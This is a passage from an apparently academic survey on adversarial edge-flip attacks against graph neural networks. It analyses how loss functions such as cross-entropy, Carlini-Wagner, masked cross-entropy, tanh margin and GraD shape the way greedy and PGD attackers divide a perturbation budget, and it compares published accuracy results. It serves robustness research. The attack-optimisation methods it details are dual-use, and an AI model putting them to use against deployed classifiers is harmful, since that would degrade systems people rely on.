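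Suppose a two-class loss gives correct nodes the weight $1-p$ and misclassified nodes no weight, so it meets both conditions. Node A has a logit margin of 0.4, and each flip lowers it by 0.25, so misclassifying it takes two flips. Node B has a margin of 2, and each flip lowers it by 0.9, so misclassifying it takes three. The weights are 0.40 for A and 0.12 for B, so the edge gradients are 0.100 and 0.107, and the attacker starts with B. After one flip, B's gradient grows to 0.22, so the second flip goes there too. With a budget of two, the attacker creates no errors, although two flips on A would have changed its prediction.

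### When nodes share edges

The independence assumption is most plausible for a small attack on a large graph, where each receptive field covers only a tiny part of the graph. It fails when one flip affects several predictions, which can help or hinder the attacker.

Suppose the budget is two edge flips. One node needs only one flip to be misclassified. Three others need two flips each, but flipping the same two edges misclassifies all three. An attacker that starts with the node needing the fewest flips has one flip left, which isn't enough for any of the others. It causes one error, while the best plan causes three. The exchange argument fails at its third step because replacing one of the three nodes with the easier one means giving up at least one of the shared edges, which loses all three errors.

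Flips can also conflict. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) note that attacking some nodes may require inserting an edge that must be absent for an attack on other nodes to succeed. The attacker then has to choose between the two groups. They say that finding the attack that changes the most predictions is usually intractable.

Schuchardt and colleagues wanted to prove that a model withstands attack. Earlier methods checked each node separately, as though the attacker could prepare a different graph for every prediction. Schuchardt and colleagues instead bound how many predictions can change when one perturbed graph has to serve them all. Their calculation counts the changes inside each node's receptive field and limits the total. On Citeseer, this raised the average number of node feature changes they could certify as harmless from 7 to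 351. The certificate covers feature changes and gives only a bound, so it doesn't measure how well any edge attack divides its budget, but it does show how much an analysis can overestimate an attacker by ignoring the shared budget.

Overlap also creates a problem for the stopping condition. If misclassified nodes have no gradient, the attacker cannot tell from the gradient that a new flip will restore one of them to its correct label. This cannot happen when nodes are independent, as the proof assumes.

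A budget that is small relative to the whole graph can still be large relative to a single neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues object that the 798 changes on Cora ML are more than 100 times the average degree of 5.68, so an attacker could completely rewire many neighbourhoods. They add a limit on the changes around each node and provide an attack that respects both this limit and the overall budget. Such a limit also restricts how much of the budget a cross-entropy attack can use on one example. If each of the three examples could take at most one push, the attacker would still push the example at 0.1 first, but would have to use the second push on the example at 0.55.

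### Cross-entropy and the margin losses

Cross-entropy violates the stopping condition because its weight $1-p$ is largest on badly misclassified nodes. It meets the nearness condition when there are two classes, but with more it can rank correctly classified nodes in the wrong order. For example, a node with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 has a margin of 0.05 and a weight of 0.5, while one with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a larger margin, 0.1, but also a larger weight, 0.6.

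The main alternative in graph attacks is the Carlini-Wagner loss, named after two researchers who work on image attacks. Geisler and colleagues use the version that Xu and colleagues had applied to graphs:

$$\mathrm{CW} = \min\Big(\max_{c\neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*},\ 0\Big)$$

This is the negated logit margin, cut off at zero once the node is misclassified. Without the cut-off, it is the plain margin loss, $\max_{c\neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}$. The names vary across papers. For example, Zhang and colleagues call a margin over probabilities "Carlini-Wagner" even though it has no cut-off. The missing cut-off does no harm in their attack, which targets one node at a time.

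In the three-example case, the losses give these weights, meaning the size of the gradient with respect to the true logit:

| $p$ | Logit margin | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Plain margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

The plain margin loss breaks both conditions, because it pulls equally on every example. The Carlini-Wagner loss meets the stopping condition but breaks the nearness condition, because it pulls equally on every correct one. (Masked cross-entropy keeps the cross-entropy weights of 0.10 and 0.45 and drops the 0.90.)

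An attacker who follows the Carlini-Wagner gradient is indifferent between the first two examples. An attacker who maximises the loss itself does worse, because a full push raises the loss by 1 on the example at 0.90 but by only 0.20 on the example at 0.55, where the cut-off discards the rest. With a budget of one or two pushes, this attacker therefore spends everything on the confident example, which takes three pushes to flip. This is the worst case that Geisler and colleagues describe, in which the attacker uses the whole budget on confident nodes without flipping any.

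Their experiments show a milder version of this. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the attack targeted correctly classified nodes but did not favour those with small margins. The attacked nodes were spread over the range of margins in about the same proportions as in the clean graph.

Geisler and colleagues also compared the accuracy left after attacks on Cora ML, where a standard graph network starts at 82.7%:

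| Attack and budget | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Plain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 5% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 75.1% |
| Greedy, 10% | 73.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| Greedy, 25% | 66.0% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| PGD, 5% | 76.7% | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| PGD, 10% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 73.3% |
| PGD, 25% | 61.8% | 66.6% | 60.1% |

With a budget of 1%, the losses differed by no more than half a percentage point.

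In the greedy attacks, both margin losses did better than cross-entropy. That fits the diagnosis, since cross-entropy favours misclassified nodes and the plain margin loss treats them like any other node. The plain margin loss also lowered accuracy more than the Carlini-Wagner loss in every row, which is harder to reconcile with Definition 1 because the plain loss breaks both of its conditions. One possible reason is that the plain loss still rewards keeping a misclassified node misclassified, so it discourages flips that would correct earlier errors.

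Under PGD, the Carlini-Wagner loss did even worse than cross-entropy. Geisler and colleagues trace this partly to the loss's stopping condition. Once a node is misclassified, the edges responsible get no further gradient, but the projection keeps lowering their flip probabilities until the node is classified correctly again. On PubMed, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack began to oscillate around 70% after about 25 steps.

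## Masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin loss

Under PGD, an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss causes misclassifications but later reverses many of them. Geisler and colleagues propose two other losses. Masked cross-entropy follows Definition 1 as closely as possible and works best in greedy attacks. The tanh margin loss satisfies only part of that definition so that it also works with PGD.

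### Leaving out the nodes that are already wrong

Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy, averaged only over the set $V^+$ of nodes that the model still classifies correctly:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \frac{1}{|V^+|}\sum_{i \in V^+} -\log p^{(i)}_{c^*}$$

A node drops out of the average when its prediction flips, and comes back if a later change restores its label. Attackers can apply the same mask to the pixels of an image.

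In the three-example case, the weights are 0.10 for the example at 0.9, 0.45 for the one at 0.55 and 0 for the one at 0.1. They omit the factor $1/|V^+|$, which scales every edge's gradient equally and so doesn't change which flip comes first. A greedy attacker pushes the example at 0.55 first. Once that example is misclassified, its weight is 0, so the attacker uses the remaining pushes on the example at 0.9. After four pushes, all three predictions are wrong.

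The gradient of this loss is useful for choosing the attack's next step, but the loss value is an unreliable measure of the attack's success. Before the first push, the average loss over the two correct examples is 0.35. The push flips the example whose correct class had probability 0.55, which removes it from the average. Only the confident example's loss of 0.11 remains, so the loss falls even though the number of errors rises. An attacker who keeps the step with the highest loss would therefore discard the successful push, so accuracy is a safer measure of success.

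With two classes, masked cross-entropy always meets both conditions of Definition 1. The probability margin is $\psi = 2p - 1$, so the weight of a correctly classified node is $1-p = (1-\psi)/2$, which shrinks as the margin grows. With more classes, the mask still enforces the stopping condition, but the weight no longer depends on the margin alone, so correctly classified nodes can be ranked in the wrong order, as under plain cross-entropy.

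The attacker may misorder some uncertain nodes, but will not rank a confidently classified node above one on the decision boundary unless flips affect the confident node much more strongly. At the boundary, the true class ties with another class, so $p$ is at most 0.5 and the weight is at least 0.5, however many classes there are. A correct node with $p$ above 0.5 always has a weight below 0.5.

### How PGD loses its errors

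In a greedy attack, a flipped edge nearly always stays flipped. Once a node is misclassified, the attacker can ignore it and spend the rest of the budget elsewhere. If a later flip nearby corrects the node's classification, the node returns to $V^+$ with a small margin and usually a high weight, and the attacker can target it again.

PGD never commits to a flip until the end, since every step changes the values of all the candidates. Geisler and colleagues split the step into two competing terms. With $x_t$ for the vector of values after step $t$, it reads

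$$x_t = \Pi_{[0,1]}\big(x_{t-1} + \underbrace{\alpha_t \nabla \mathcal{L}'(x_{t-1})}_{\text{update}} - \underbrace{\mu_t \mathbf{1}}_{\text{correction}}\big)$$

The update raises the values of flips that increase the loss. The projection then subtracts the same amount, $\mu_t$, from every value. This amount is zero until the budget is tight. After that, a flip keeps its value only if its gradient offsets the subtraction.

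Under masked cross-entropy, as under the Carlini-Wagner loss, the flips that caused an error get no gradient update, but the correction still applies to them. Their values shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again. The gradient then returns, the values rise, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model misclassifies a node whenever the value of one flip is above 0.5. At each step, the update adds 0.15 if the prediction is correct, and the correction always subtracts 0.05. Starting from 0.45, the value rises to 0.55, and the node is misclassified. The next step has no update, so the value falls to 0.50 and the node is classified correctly again. The value then rises to 0.60, falls to 0.55 and 0.50, and keeps repeating this cycle. Whether the node ends up misclassified depends on the step at which the attack stops.

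The cycle also does harm when the attacker converts the values into real flips, because a random draw includes a flip with a value of 0.55 only slightly more than half the time. Geisler and colleagues reduce this risk by also trying the set of flips with the largest values, but that set can contain only as many flips as the budget allows, and many candidates may be fluctuating around similar values.

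### Paying for a safe distance

Geisler and colleagues respond by asking the attacker to push a node some way past the boundary, so that a small loss of value does not restore the correct label. Their Definition 2 replaces the earlier conditions with these two:

$$\text{Saturation:}\quad \lim_{\psi\to -1^+}\mathcal{L}' < \infty$$

$$\text{Two-sided nearness:}\quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{c^*}}\bigg|_{\psi_0} < \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{c^*}}\bigg|_{\psi_1} < 0$$

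The second condition must hold for any $0<\psi_0<\psi_1<1$ and for any $-1<\psi_1<\psi_0<0$. In both cases $\psi_0$ is the margin closer to zero, so the gradient's magnitude must shrink with distance from the boundary on either side. Unlike Definition 1, Definition 2 requires that it never reach zero. Saturation limits how much loss an attacker can gain from any one node. Cross-entropy fails the saturation condition because it grows without limit as the model becomes more certain of a wrong class.

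The tanh margin loss is the hyperbolic tangent of the negated logit margin:

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\Big)$$

The tanh margin loss runs from $-1$ for a confidently correct node to $1$ for a confidently wrong one. If $m$ is the logit margin, the weight at the true logit is $1-\tanh^2(m)$, which equals 1 at the boundary and is symmetric around it. In the three-example case, the weights are about 0.05, 0.96 and 0.05, so the attacker strongly favors the example at 0.55 and mostly ignores the other two.

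With two classes, the tanh margin loss has nearly the same curve as mean absolute error, whose gradient is also largest at $p=0.5$ and shrinks on both sides. Mean absolute error equals $1-\tanh(m/2)$, so doubling the logits and subtracting 1 gives the tanh margin loss. Mean absolute error made training less sensitive to wrong labels because it gives little weight to examples that the model confidently gets wrong. For the same reason, the tanh margin loss keeps an attack from using its budget on such examples.

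With more than two classes, the tanh margin loss can order nodes differently from Definition 2, because the definition measures margins in probabilities and the loss uses logits. A node with probabilities 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28 has a probability margin of 0.08 and a logit margin of 0.22. A node with probabilities 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05 has a probability margin of 0.09 and a logit margin of 0.19. The loss gives the second node more weight although its probability margin is larger, but the weights are 0.95 and 0.96, so the difference hardly matters.

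In the PGD example, suppose the update now adds 0.15 times the node's weight and the correction still subtracts 0.05. A flip then gains value as long as the weight is above one third, which means a logit margin between about $-1.1$ and $1.1$. Because the pull continues after a node crosses the boundary, the node keeps moving until its margin reaches $-1.1$, where the two terms balance, or until the flip's value reaches 1. If the node drifts back, its weight rises and the update pushes it out again. Flips that target correctly classified nodes with margins above 1.1 lose value, and those nodes drop out of the attack.

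Cross-entropy has no such resting point, so the flips aimed at a misclassified node gain value ever faster and crowd out the rest.

### A cost in greedy attacks

Geisler and colleagues do not prove a counterpart of Proposition 1 for Definition 2, and the three-example case shows why a greedy attacker may prefer the mask. After one push on the example at 0.55, its logit margin is $-0.80$ and its tanh weight is still 0.56, compared with 0.05 for the confident example. The attacker therefore pushes it again, to a margin of $-1.80$ and a weight of 0.10, and then a third time. At the fourth push, the examples at 0.9 and 0.1 have the same weight, so the attacker cannot tell from the gradient that only one of them is worth attacking. Four pushes have created one new error, compared with two under masked cross-entropy.

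The failure here comes from the greedy search, not the loss. The total loss over the three examples is highest when the attacker uses one push on the example at 0.55 and three on the one at 0.9, which makes every prediction wrong. The greedy attacker doesn't find this allocation because the gradient at a confident example is too small to reflect the effect of three pushes.

### Comparing seven losses

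Geisler and colleagues tested these two losses against cross-entropy, the plain margin loss, the Carlini-Wagner loss and two more:

- **Non-target cross-entropy** is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class. Its weight at the true logit is $p$, so it favours the nodes that the model classifies most confidently. (Geisler and colleagues' own table credits it with the nearness condition of Definition 1, but this derivative rules that out.)
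- **The ELU margin loss** behaves like the plain margin loss on correct nodes, with a weight of 1. On misclassified nodes the weight fades smoothly as $e^m$, where the Carlini-Wagner loss cuts it off at once.

They attacked a standard graph convolutional network with each loss, once greedily and once with PGD, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table gives the weights in the three-example case and the accuracy on Cora ML after the attacks changed 10% of the edges. Clean accuracy was 82.7%.

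| Loss | Weight at $p=0.90$ | Weight at $p=0.55$ | Weight at $p=0.10$ | Greedy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Plain margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Non-target cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| ELU margin | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | 64.1% | 73.6% |
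| Tanh margin | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 65.3% | 66.2% |

The cleanest test of the mask is the comparison between cross-entropy and masked cross-entropy, because the two treat correct nodes identically and differ only on misclassified ones. In the greedy attack, the mask doubles the damage, from a loss of 9.1 percentage points to 18.6. Under PGD it makes the attack slightly weaker. (With budgets of 1% and 5% the mask still helped PGD, but by less than one point.)

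The Carlini-Wagner, ELU and plain margin losses allow a similar comparison, since all three give correctly classified nodes a weight of 1. On misclassified nodes, the weight is zero under Carlini-Wagner, fades under ELU and stays at 1 under the plain margin loss. Accuracy after PGD falls in that order, from 75.1% to 74.2% to 73.3%. With a budget of 25%, the gaps are wider, at 66.6%, 63.1% and 60.1%. This fits the oscillation account well, in which a loss that keeps more weight on misclassified nodes leaves more of them misclassified after the correction.

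But that pull is not enough by itself, since cross-entropy has plenty of it and still leaves accuracy almost six points higher than the tanh margin loss. Of the seven losses, only the tanh margin both favours nodes near the boundary and keeps pulling on them after they flip. It is also the only one that beat cross-entropy under PGD at this budget.

The tanh margin loss had its largest relative advantage over cross-entropy at small budgets. With a budget of 1% of the edges, PGD lowered accuracy by 3.0 points with the tanh margin loss and by 1.2 with cross-entropy. At 25%, it lowered accuracy by 29.0 and 20.9 points. One would expect this pattern if cross-entropy wastes budget on a limited number of misclassified nodes. The figures at 1% are uncertain, though, because the reported errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points are large compared with a fall of 1.2.

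Results on Citeseer were similar, except that masked cross-entropy was not clearly better than the tanh margin loss in greedy attacks. With 10% of the edges changed, the greedy attack reduced accuracy to 57.4% with masked cross-entropy, 56.9% with the tanh margin loss and 64.8% with cross-entropy. PGD reduced it to 59.4% with the tanh margin loss and 64.3% with cross-entropy. For a greedy attack on PubMed, Geisler and colleagues describe the benefit of the mask once as a gain of "more than 200%" and once as a drop in accuracy twice as large as with cross-entropy. The Cora ML figures support the second, more modest claim.

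Geisler and colleagues also found that on directed graphs, PGD with the tanh margin loss concentrated its budget on nodes near the decision boundary. This held for all four citation graphs and for budgets from 0.1% to 10%. On undirected graphs, it also attacked nodes classified with high confidence, as cross-entropy did.

After this comparison, the greedy attacks used masked cross-entropy and the others used the tanh margin loss. Neither combination is always better. On the standard network, the greedy attack with masked cross-entropy left 64.1% accuracy, slightly less than PGD with the tanh margin loss.

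### Where cross-entropy held its own

Some results from the same experiments favour cross-entropy. Geisler and colleagues took the graphs they had altered to attack the standard network and used them against seven other models. On four of these, PGD with the tanh margin loss did more damage than PGD with cross-entropy at every budget. The exceptions are three defended models, which replace the usual averaging over neighbours with a smooth version of a median (Soft Median) or of a medoid, the most central neighbour (Soft Medoid). GDC and PPRGo are two ways of widening each node's neighbourhood before the neighbours are combined.

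| Accuracy left on Cora ML, PGD | 5%: cross-entropy | 5%: tanh margin | 10%: cross-entropy | 10%: tanh margin | 25%: cross-entropy | 25%: tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Median GDC | 77.5% | 77.9% | 74.5% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| Soft Median PPRGo | 78.6% | 78.7% | 76.2% | 76.9% | 69.2% | 73.9% |
| Soft Medoid GDC | 77.7% | 78.2% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 68.8% | 72.7% |

On Citeseer, cross-entropy also did more damage to all three at budgets of 10% and 25%. Geisler and colleagues conclude that, with a few exceptions, their choice of losses holds for any model. That seems too strong, because the exceptions cover three of the eight models and grow with the budget.

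The design of these defences may explain cross-entropy's lead. A median hardly moves when one neighbour out of five is malicious, and an attacker can move it arbitrarily far only by controlling at least half of the neighbours. The tanh margin loss spreads flips thinly, with just enough at each node to fool the standard network, and a median filters out much of their effect. Cross-entropy concentrates flips on the same nodes, so it is more likely to overwhelm the median at some of them. This would also explain why its lead grows with the budget. Geisler and colleagues did not test this explanation, and confirming it would require counting the flips per node.

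These are transfer results, so they show how well an attack on one model carries over to another, not which loss is better for attacking the defended model directly. Geisler and colleagues also attacked Soft Median GDC directly, using the tanh margin loss with PR-BCD, their version of PGD that works on random blocks of edges. At a 10% budget, this attack reduced accuracy on Cora ML to 69.0%, compared with 74.5% and 75.8% for the two transfer attacks. Adapting the attack instead of transferring it therefore made more difference than the choice of loss. But without a direct attack that uses cross-entropy, we can't rank the two losses on this defence.

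*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* gives a broader reason not to rely on transfer results. It examines seven popular defences, nearly all of which earlier researchers had tested only with attacks that ignored the defence. Against attacks designed for each defence, most did little or no better than an undefended model.

The greedy method and PGD also differ more clearly in the direct attacks. Against the standard network at a 10% budget, the greedy block attack with masked cross-entropy left 61.9% accuracy, and PR-BCD with the tanh margin loss left 63.5%. Against Soft Median GDC, the greedy attack left 74.9%, almost six points more than PR-BCD. Geisler and colleagues infer that the gradient on the clean graph predicts the effect of a flip very well for the standard network and less well for the defended one. The two attacks differ in both loss and search method, so how much of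 the gap is due to either is unclear from this comparison.

### Larger budgets

On arXiv, the ELU margin loss slightly outperformed the tanh margin loss once the budget exceeded 7.5% of the edges. The weights may explain this. For a node with two classes and $p=0.99$, the weight is about 0.0004 under the tanh margin, 0.01 under cross-entropy and 1 under the ELU margin. An attacker with a small budget loses nothing by ignoring such nodes, but one with a large budget runs out of easy nodes and needs a loss that still has a useful gradient on nodes the model classifies confidently.

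Geisler and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that an attacker with enough budget to flip most nodes may do better to begin with the confident ones, which take the longest to flip. They consider budgets above 25% unrealistic for most applications. The crossover on arXiv comes much earlier, probably because the budget per attacked node is larger there.

The greedy results on Cora ML show the same tendency more weakly. With a budget of 25% of the edges, the ELU margin left accuracy at 53.5% and the tanh margin at 54.1%, while masked cross-entropy was stronger than both, leaving 50.9%. Under PGD, the tanh margin still beat the ELU margin by more than nine points.

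### Later tests in evasion attacks

Other researchers soon adopted the tanh margin loss. Gosch and colleagues cited the analysis by Geisler and colleagues and used the loss in PGD, PR-BCD and their own attack, which limits the changes around each node. They used it to measure the robustness of trained graph models, which shows that it had become a standard choice, but they did not set out to compare it with other losses.

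The genetic search of Akhondzadeh and colleagues provides a more informative test, because the search method stayed the same while the score changed. The search did much better with accuracy as its score than with cross-entropy, and the tanh margin loss did almost as well as accuracy. Replacing cross-entropy with the tanh margin therefore seems to recover most of what an attacker loses by not optimising accuracy directly.

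Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the genetic search lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. On the Amazon Computers graph with a 1% budget, accuracy fell to 72.9% under the genetic search and 77.3% under PR-BCD, which uses the tanh margin loss. With a 10% budget, the gap was less than two points. A better loss can explain only a small part of the genetic search's advantage, and the researchers suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima.

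They point to two weaknesses of the gradient that changing the loss would not fix. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge's value, but fully flipping the edge can have the opposite effect. It also treats each flip separately, although two flips that each lower the loss can raise it together. Giving PR-BCD more steps or larger blocks helped little, which suggests that limited computation was not the main obstacle.

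Attacks on single nodes support the same conclusion. Accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1, so it can't be used to measure a search's progress, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues used the tanh margin loss as the score instead. PR-BCD did better when only one edge could be changed, and the genetic search did better with two or more. On CoraML, PR-BCD failed to change the predictions of 16 nodes even with ten edge flips each, while the genetic search failed on two. Each node had its own budget, so dividing the budget badly can't explain this gap.

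Splitting the budget in advance strengthened attacks on arXiv, the largest graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues divided its nodes into groups and attacked them in turn, giving each group a budget proportional to its number of edges. With a 10% budget, this lowered accuracy under the genetic search from 63.5% to 47.6%. It also strengthened PR-BCD, but made no difference to the genetic search on the much smaller CoraML. The researchers attribute the gain to the search having fewer combinations to explore in each group. A fixed split rules out some good attacks, such as spending most of the budget on one fragile group, but on a graph as large as arXiv the easier search outweighed this.

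In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), the strongest attack with a budget of one to five changes is often Nettack, an older greedy method that targets single nodes and chooses edges with a simplified substitute model. These results measure how well an attacker can change one prediction with a few flips. They have little bearing on whether masked cross-entropy or the tanh margin loss divides a shared budget well, because the whole budget goes to one node.

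## Reweighting losses in graph poisoning attacks

The attacks in the previous section mostly changed a graph after training. Poisoning attacks change it before training, so each flip alters the model's parameters as well as its input. In the usual experiments, the attacker also knows the labels of only 10% of the nodes. Most remedies for this setting keep a loss close to cross-entropy and change each node's weight in it.

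### Retraining and guessed labels

The attacker retrains the substitute model before each flip, so a full gradient includes the effect of an edge on that retraining. Researchers call this a meta-gradient. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, split it into two parts. With $z_v$ for the logits of node $v$, their formula amounts to

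$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA} = \sum_v \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v}\cdot\left(\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{dA}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of an edge on the predictions with the parameters fixed. The second is its effect through training, which the attacker finds by differentiating through each training step. The loss enters only through the factor in front, which multiplies both terms. Cross-entropy therefore weights a node's total response by $1-p$, as in evasion, and retraining does not remove the bias.

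Missing labels are a separate problem. Meta-Self, the cross-entropy attack mentioned earlier, fills them in with the substitute model's predictions. This works better than using only the known labels, as the related attack Meta-Train does. When Liu and colleagues changed 5% of the edges, accuracy on Citeseer was 60.4% after Meta-Self and 65.5% after Meta-Train. On Polblogs, it was 75.8% and 83.5%, respectively.

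But many of the guessed labels are wrong. A model trained on the clean graph misclassifies about 18% of the nodes on Cora and 30% on Citeseer, and a substitute model of similar accuracy would mislabel about as many. When a guess is wrong, the attacker can mistake an existing error for a correct prediction and use flips to change it. With two classes, a successful change makes the model classify the node correctly. Even if the loss excluded every node whose prediction differs from its guessed label, the attacker would still waste some of the budget this way.

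### GraD and the raw probability

Liu and colleagues named their remedy GraD, for "gradient debias". They multiply each node's cross-entropy by the node's current confidence $p$, and treat that multiplier as a constant when they differentiate. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so the multiplier cancels it. The attacker ends up lowering the sum of the probabilities themselves:

$$\min_{\tilde{A}} \sum_v p_v \quad\text{instead of}\quad \min_{\tilde{A}} \sum_v \log p_v$$

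Here $p_v$ is the probability of the guessed class. The rest of the attack is an ordinary greedy search, and the change adds no parameters to tune.

Liu and colleagues poisoned four graphs and trained three kinds of victim on each: a graph convolutional network (GCN), which resembles the substitute model, a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSage, which combines a node with its neighbours in another way. With 5% of the edges changed, accuracy was as follows:

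| Victim and attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 81.7% | 84.0% | 69.9% | 95.4% |
| GCN, Meta-Self | 75.8% | 76.2% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| GCN, GraD | 71.4% | 75.0% | 55.8% | 69.5% |
| GAT, Meta-Self | 77.5% | 74.2% | 60.3% | 83.4% |
| GAT, GraD | 74.1% | 72.9% | 60.1% | 70.8% |
| GraphSage, Meta-Self | 74.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 64.1% |
| GraphSage, GraD | 70.6% | 74.6% | 58.8% | 66.0% |

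GraD did more damage in every case except GraphSage on Polblogs. Meta-Self's result there varied by 2.6 points between runs, so the 1.9-point gap may be chance. GraD's lead depends heavily on the graph and the victim model, ranging from 0.2 points on Citeseer to 12.6 on Polblogs, both with GAT.

### The weight that remains

Liu and colleagues describe the new gradients as "unweighted" and independent of a node's confidence. This is true of the gradient with respect to $p$, but the gradient with respect to the logits still contains the softmax factor $p(1-p)$. In the three-example case, the examples at 0.9, 0.55 and 0.1 get weights of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, respectively. GraD works because this weight is largest for nodes near the decision boundary. If every node's log-odds counted equally, the attacker would have no reason to prefer those nodes.

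The factor $p(1-p)$ also explains why nodes of middling confidence produce the largest gradients in Liu and colleagues' plots. They attribute this to such nodes lying far from the centre of any class in the network's internal representation. That may contribute, but $p(1-p)$ would produce a peak at middling confidence even if every node responded equally to its edges.

GraD's loss is equivalent to mean absolute error, since raising $2(1-p)$ is the same as lowering $p$. With two classes, it is therefore also a gentler version of the tanh margin loss. The example at 0.1 has 36% of the weight of the example at 0.55 under GraD and 5% under the tanh margin. With either loss, a greedy attacker keeps pushing the example at 0.55 after it has flipped.

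### Does the loss account for the lead?

Liu and colleagues never change only the loss in their main experiments, so these don't show how much of GraD's lead over Meta-Self comes from the loss. The loss is the obvious explanation, because both attacks use the same substitute model design, guess labels in the same way and choose flips greedily. But the two implementations may also differ in some other way. Liu and colleagues ran the earlier attacks from published code and report that GraD was slightly faster than Meta-Self, though replacing a logarithm with a raw probability should save almost no time.

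Two later groups ran both attacks again, with mixed results. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, used the original code for each method, as did Yoon and colleagues. The table gives GraD's lead over Meta-Self in percentage points, against a GCN with 5% of the edges changed:

| Experiment | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4.4 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
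| Yoon and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Peng and Xu | 5.7 | 0.7 | 7.9 | 3.2 |

The near-zero leads in the middle row may come partly from the choice of data. Yoon and colleagues used only the largest connected part of each graph. For Citeseer, that part has 2,110 nodes, while the full graph used in the first row has 3,312. But Polblogs has the same 1,222 nodes in both experiments, and GraD's lead there still fell from 6.3 points to 1.5. GraD's results also varied more between runs in the middle row, by 2.4 points on Cora. GraD is probably the stronger attack on average, but its published margin doesn't reliably measure how much the loss contributes.

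### Flips near the training nodes

Yoon and colleagues found another imbalance. On Citeseer, with 10% of the nodes labelled, Meta-Self flipped about 182 edges on average, and almost every one touched a labelled node. GraD's flips followed the same pattern. PGD with cross-entropy, which does not differentiate through training, placed two thirds of its flips between pairs of unlabelled nodes.

The cause is the second term of the meta-gradient. The substitute model trains only on the labelled nodes, so edges near those nodes have by far the most effect on its parameters. Yoon and colleagues tried training the model once and then freezing it, which reduced the imbalance but made the attack much weaker. Their method, Metacon, keeps the retraining and adds a term for unlabelled nodes to the substitute model's training loss. This term is lower when the model gives a node similar predictions in the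 original graph and in a randomly altered copy, and gives different nodes different predictions. With ordinary cross-entropy as the attack loss, the better version of Metacon lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points more than Meta-Self did on the four graphs.

This makes it harder to infer an attacker's targets from where the edges are flipped. In a poisoning attack, the attacker may flip an edge next to a labelled node to change the model's parameters and, through them, the prediction for a distant node. The weights in the attack loss determine which nodes' predictions count, and those nodes need not be near the flipped edges.

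### Weights from certified robustness

A flip on a misclassified node is wasted, but so is a flip on a node that the attacker can never afford to change. Wang, Pang and Dong, in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, start from the second kind of waste. They borrow a tool from defenders called randomised smoothing, which gives a number of edge flips that provably cannot change a node's prediction. For poisoning it works like this:

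1. Make 20 noisy copies of the graph, in each of which every possible edge keeps its state with probability 0.999 and flips otherwise.
2. Train a separate model on each copy.
3. For each node, count how many of the models predict the correct class, and turn the count into a cautious lower estimate of the probability of a correct prediction under noise.
4. Convert this estimate into the certified size $K$, the number of flips that cannot change the majority prediction.

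Each node's loss is then multiplied by

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{aK}}$$

With $a = 1$, the value Wang and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the weight is 0.5 for a node with $K=0$, 0.27 for $K=1$ and less than 0.01 for $K=5$. The count from 20 models can take only 21 values, so the weights are fairly coarse. For evasion, the trained model stays the same, so they can use 200 noisy graphs.

Wang and colleagues added the weights to four attacks, with a large budget of 20% of the edges. The cleanest test is the evasion attack that uses PGD with cross-entropy, because only the attack loss changes. Accuracy on Cora fell to 66% with the weights and 71% without them. The weights helped the poisoning attacks somewhat more. Accuracy fell to 62% instead of 68% under Meta-Train, and to 55% instead of 62% under Minmax, a poisoning attack by Xu and colleagues. But in these attacks Wang and colleagues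 also weighted the substitute model's training loss, so part of the gain may come from a substitute model that learned mainly from fragile nodes.

The paper also tested weights that take less compute. Weighting low-degree nodes more heavily brought Meta-Train on Cora only from 68% to 66%, and random weights between 0 and 1 made the attack worse, at 72%. Reweighting alone therefore does not help, and degree captures only part of what makes a node easy to flip.

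The guarantee covers only correct predictions, so certified sizes give no useful information about misclassified nodes. The natural value for these nodes is $K = 0$, which gives them the highest weight. Cross-entropy already favours them, and this weighting adds to that effect. Han, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, plotted each node's gradient against its margin on Cora and found that nodes with negative margins still had large gradients under the certified weights.

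### Weights from the margin

Han and colleagues propose weights that fall off on both sides of the decision boundary. With $m$ for the logit margin, the multiplier is

$$w = \alpha\, e^{-\beta m^2}$$

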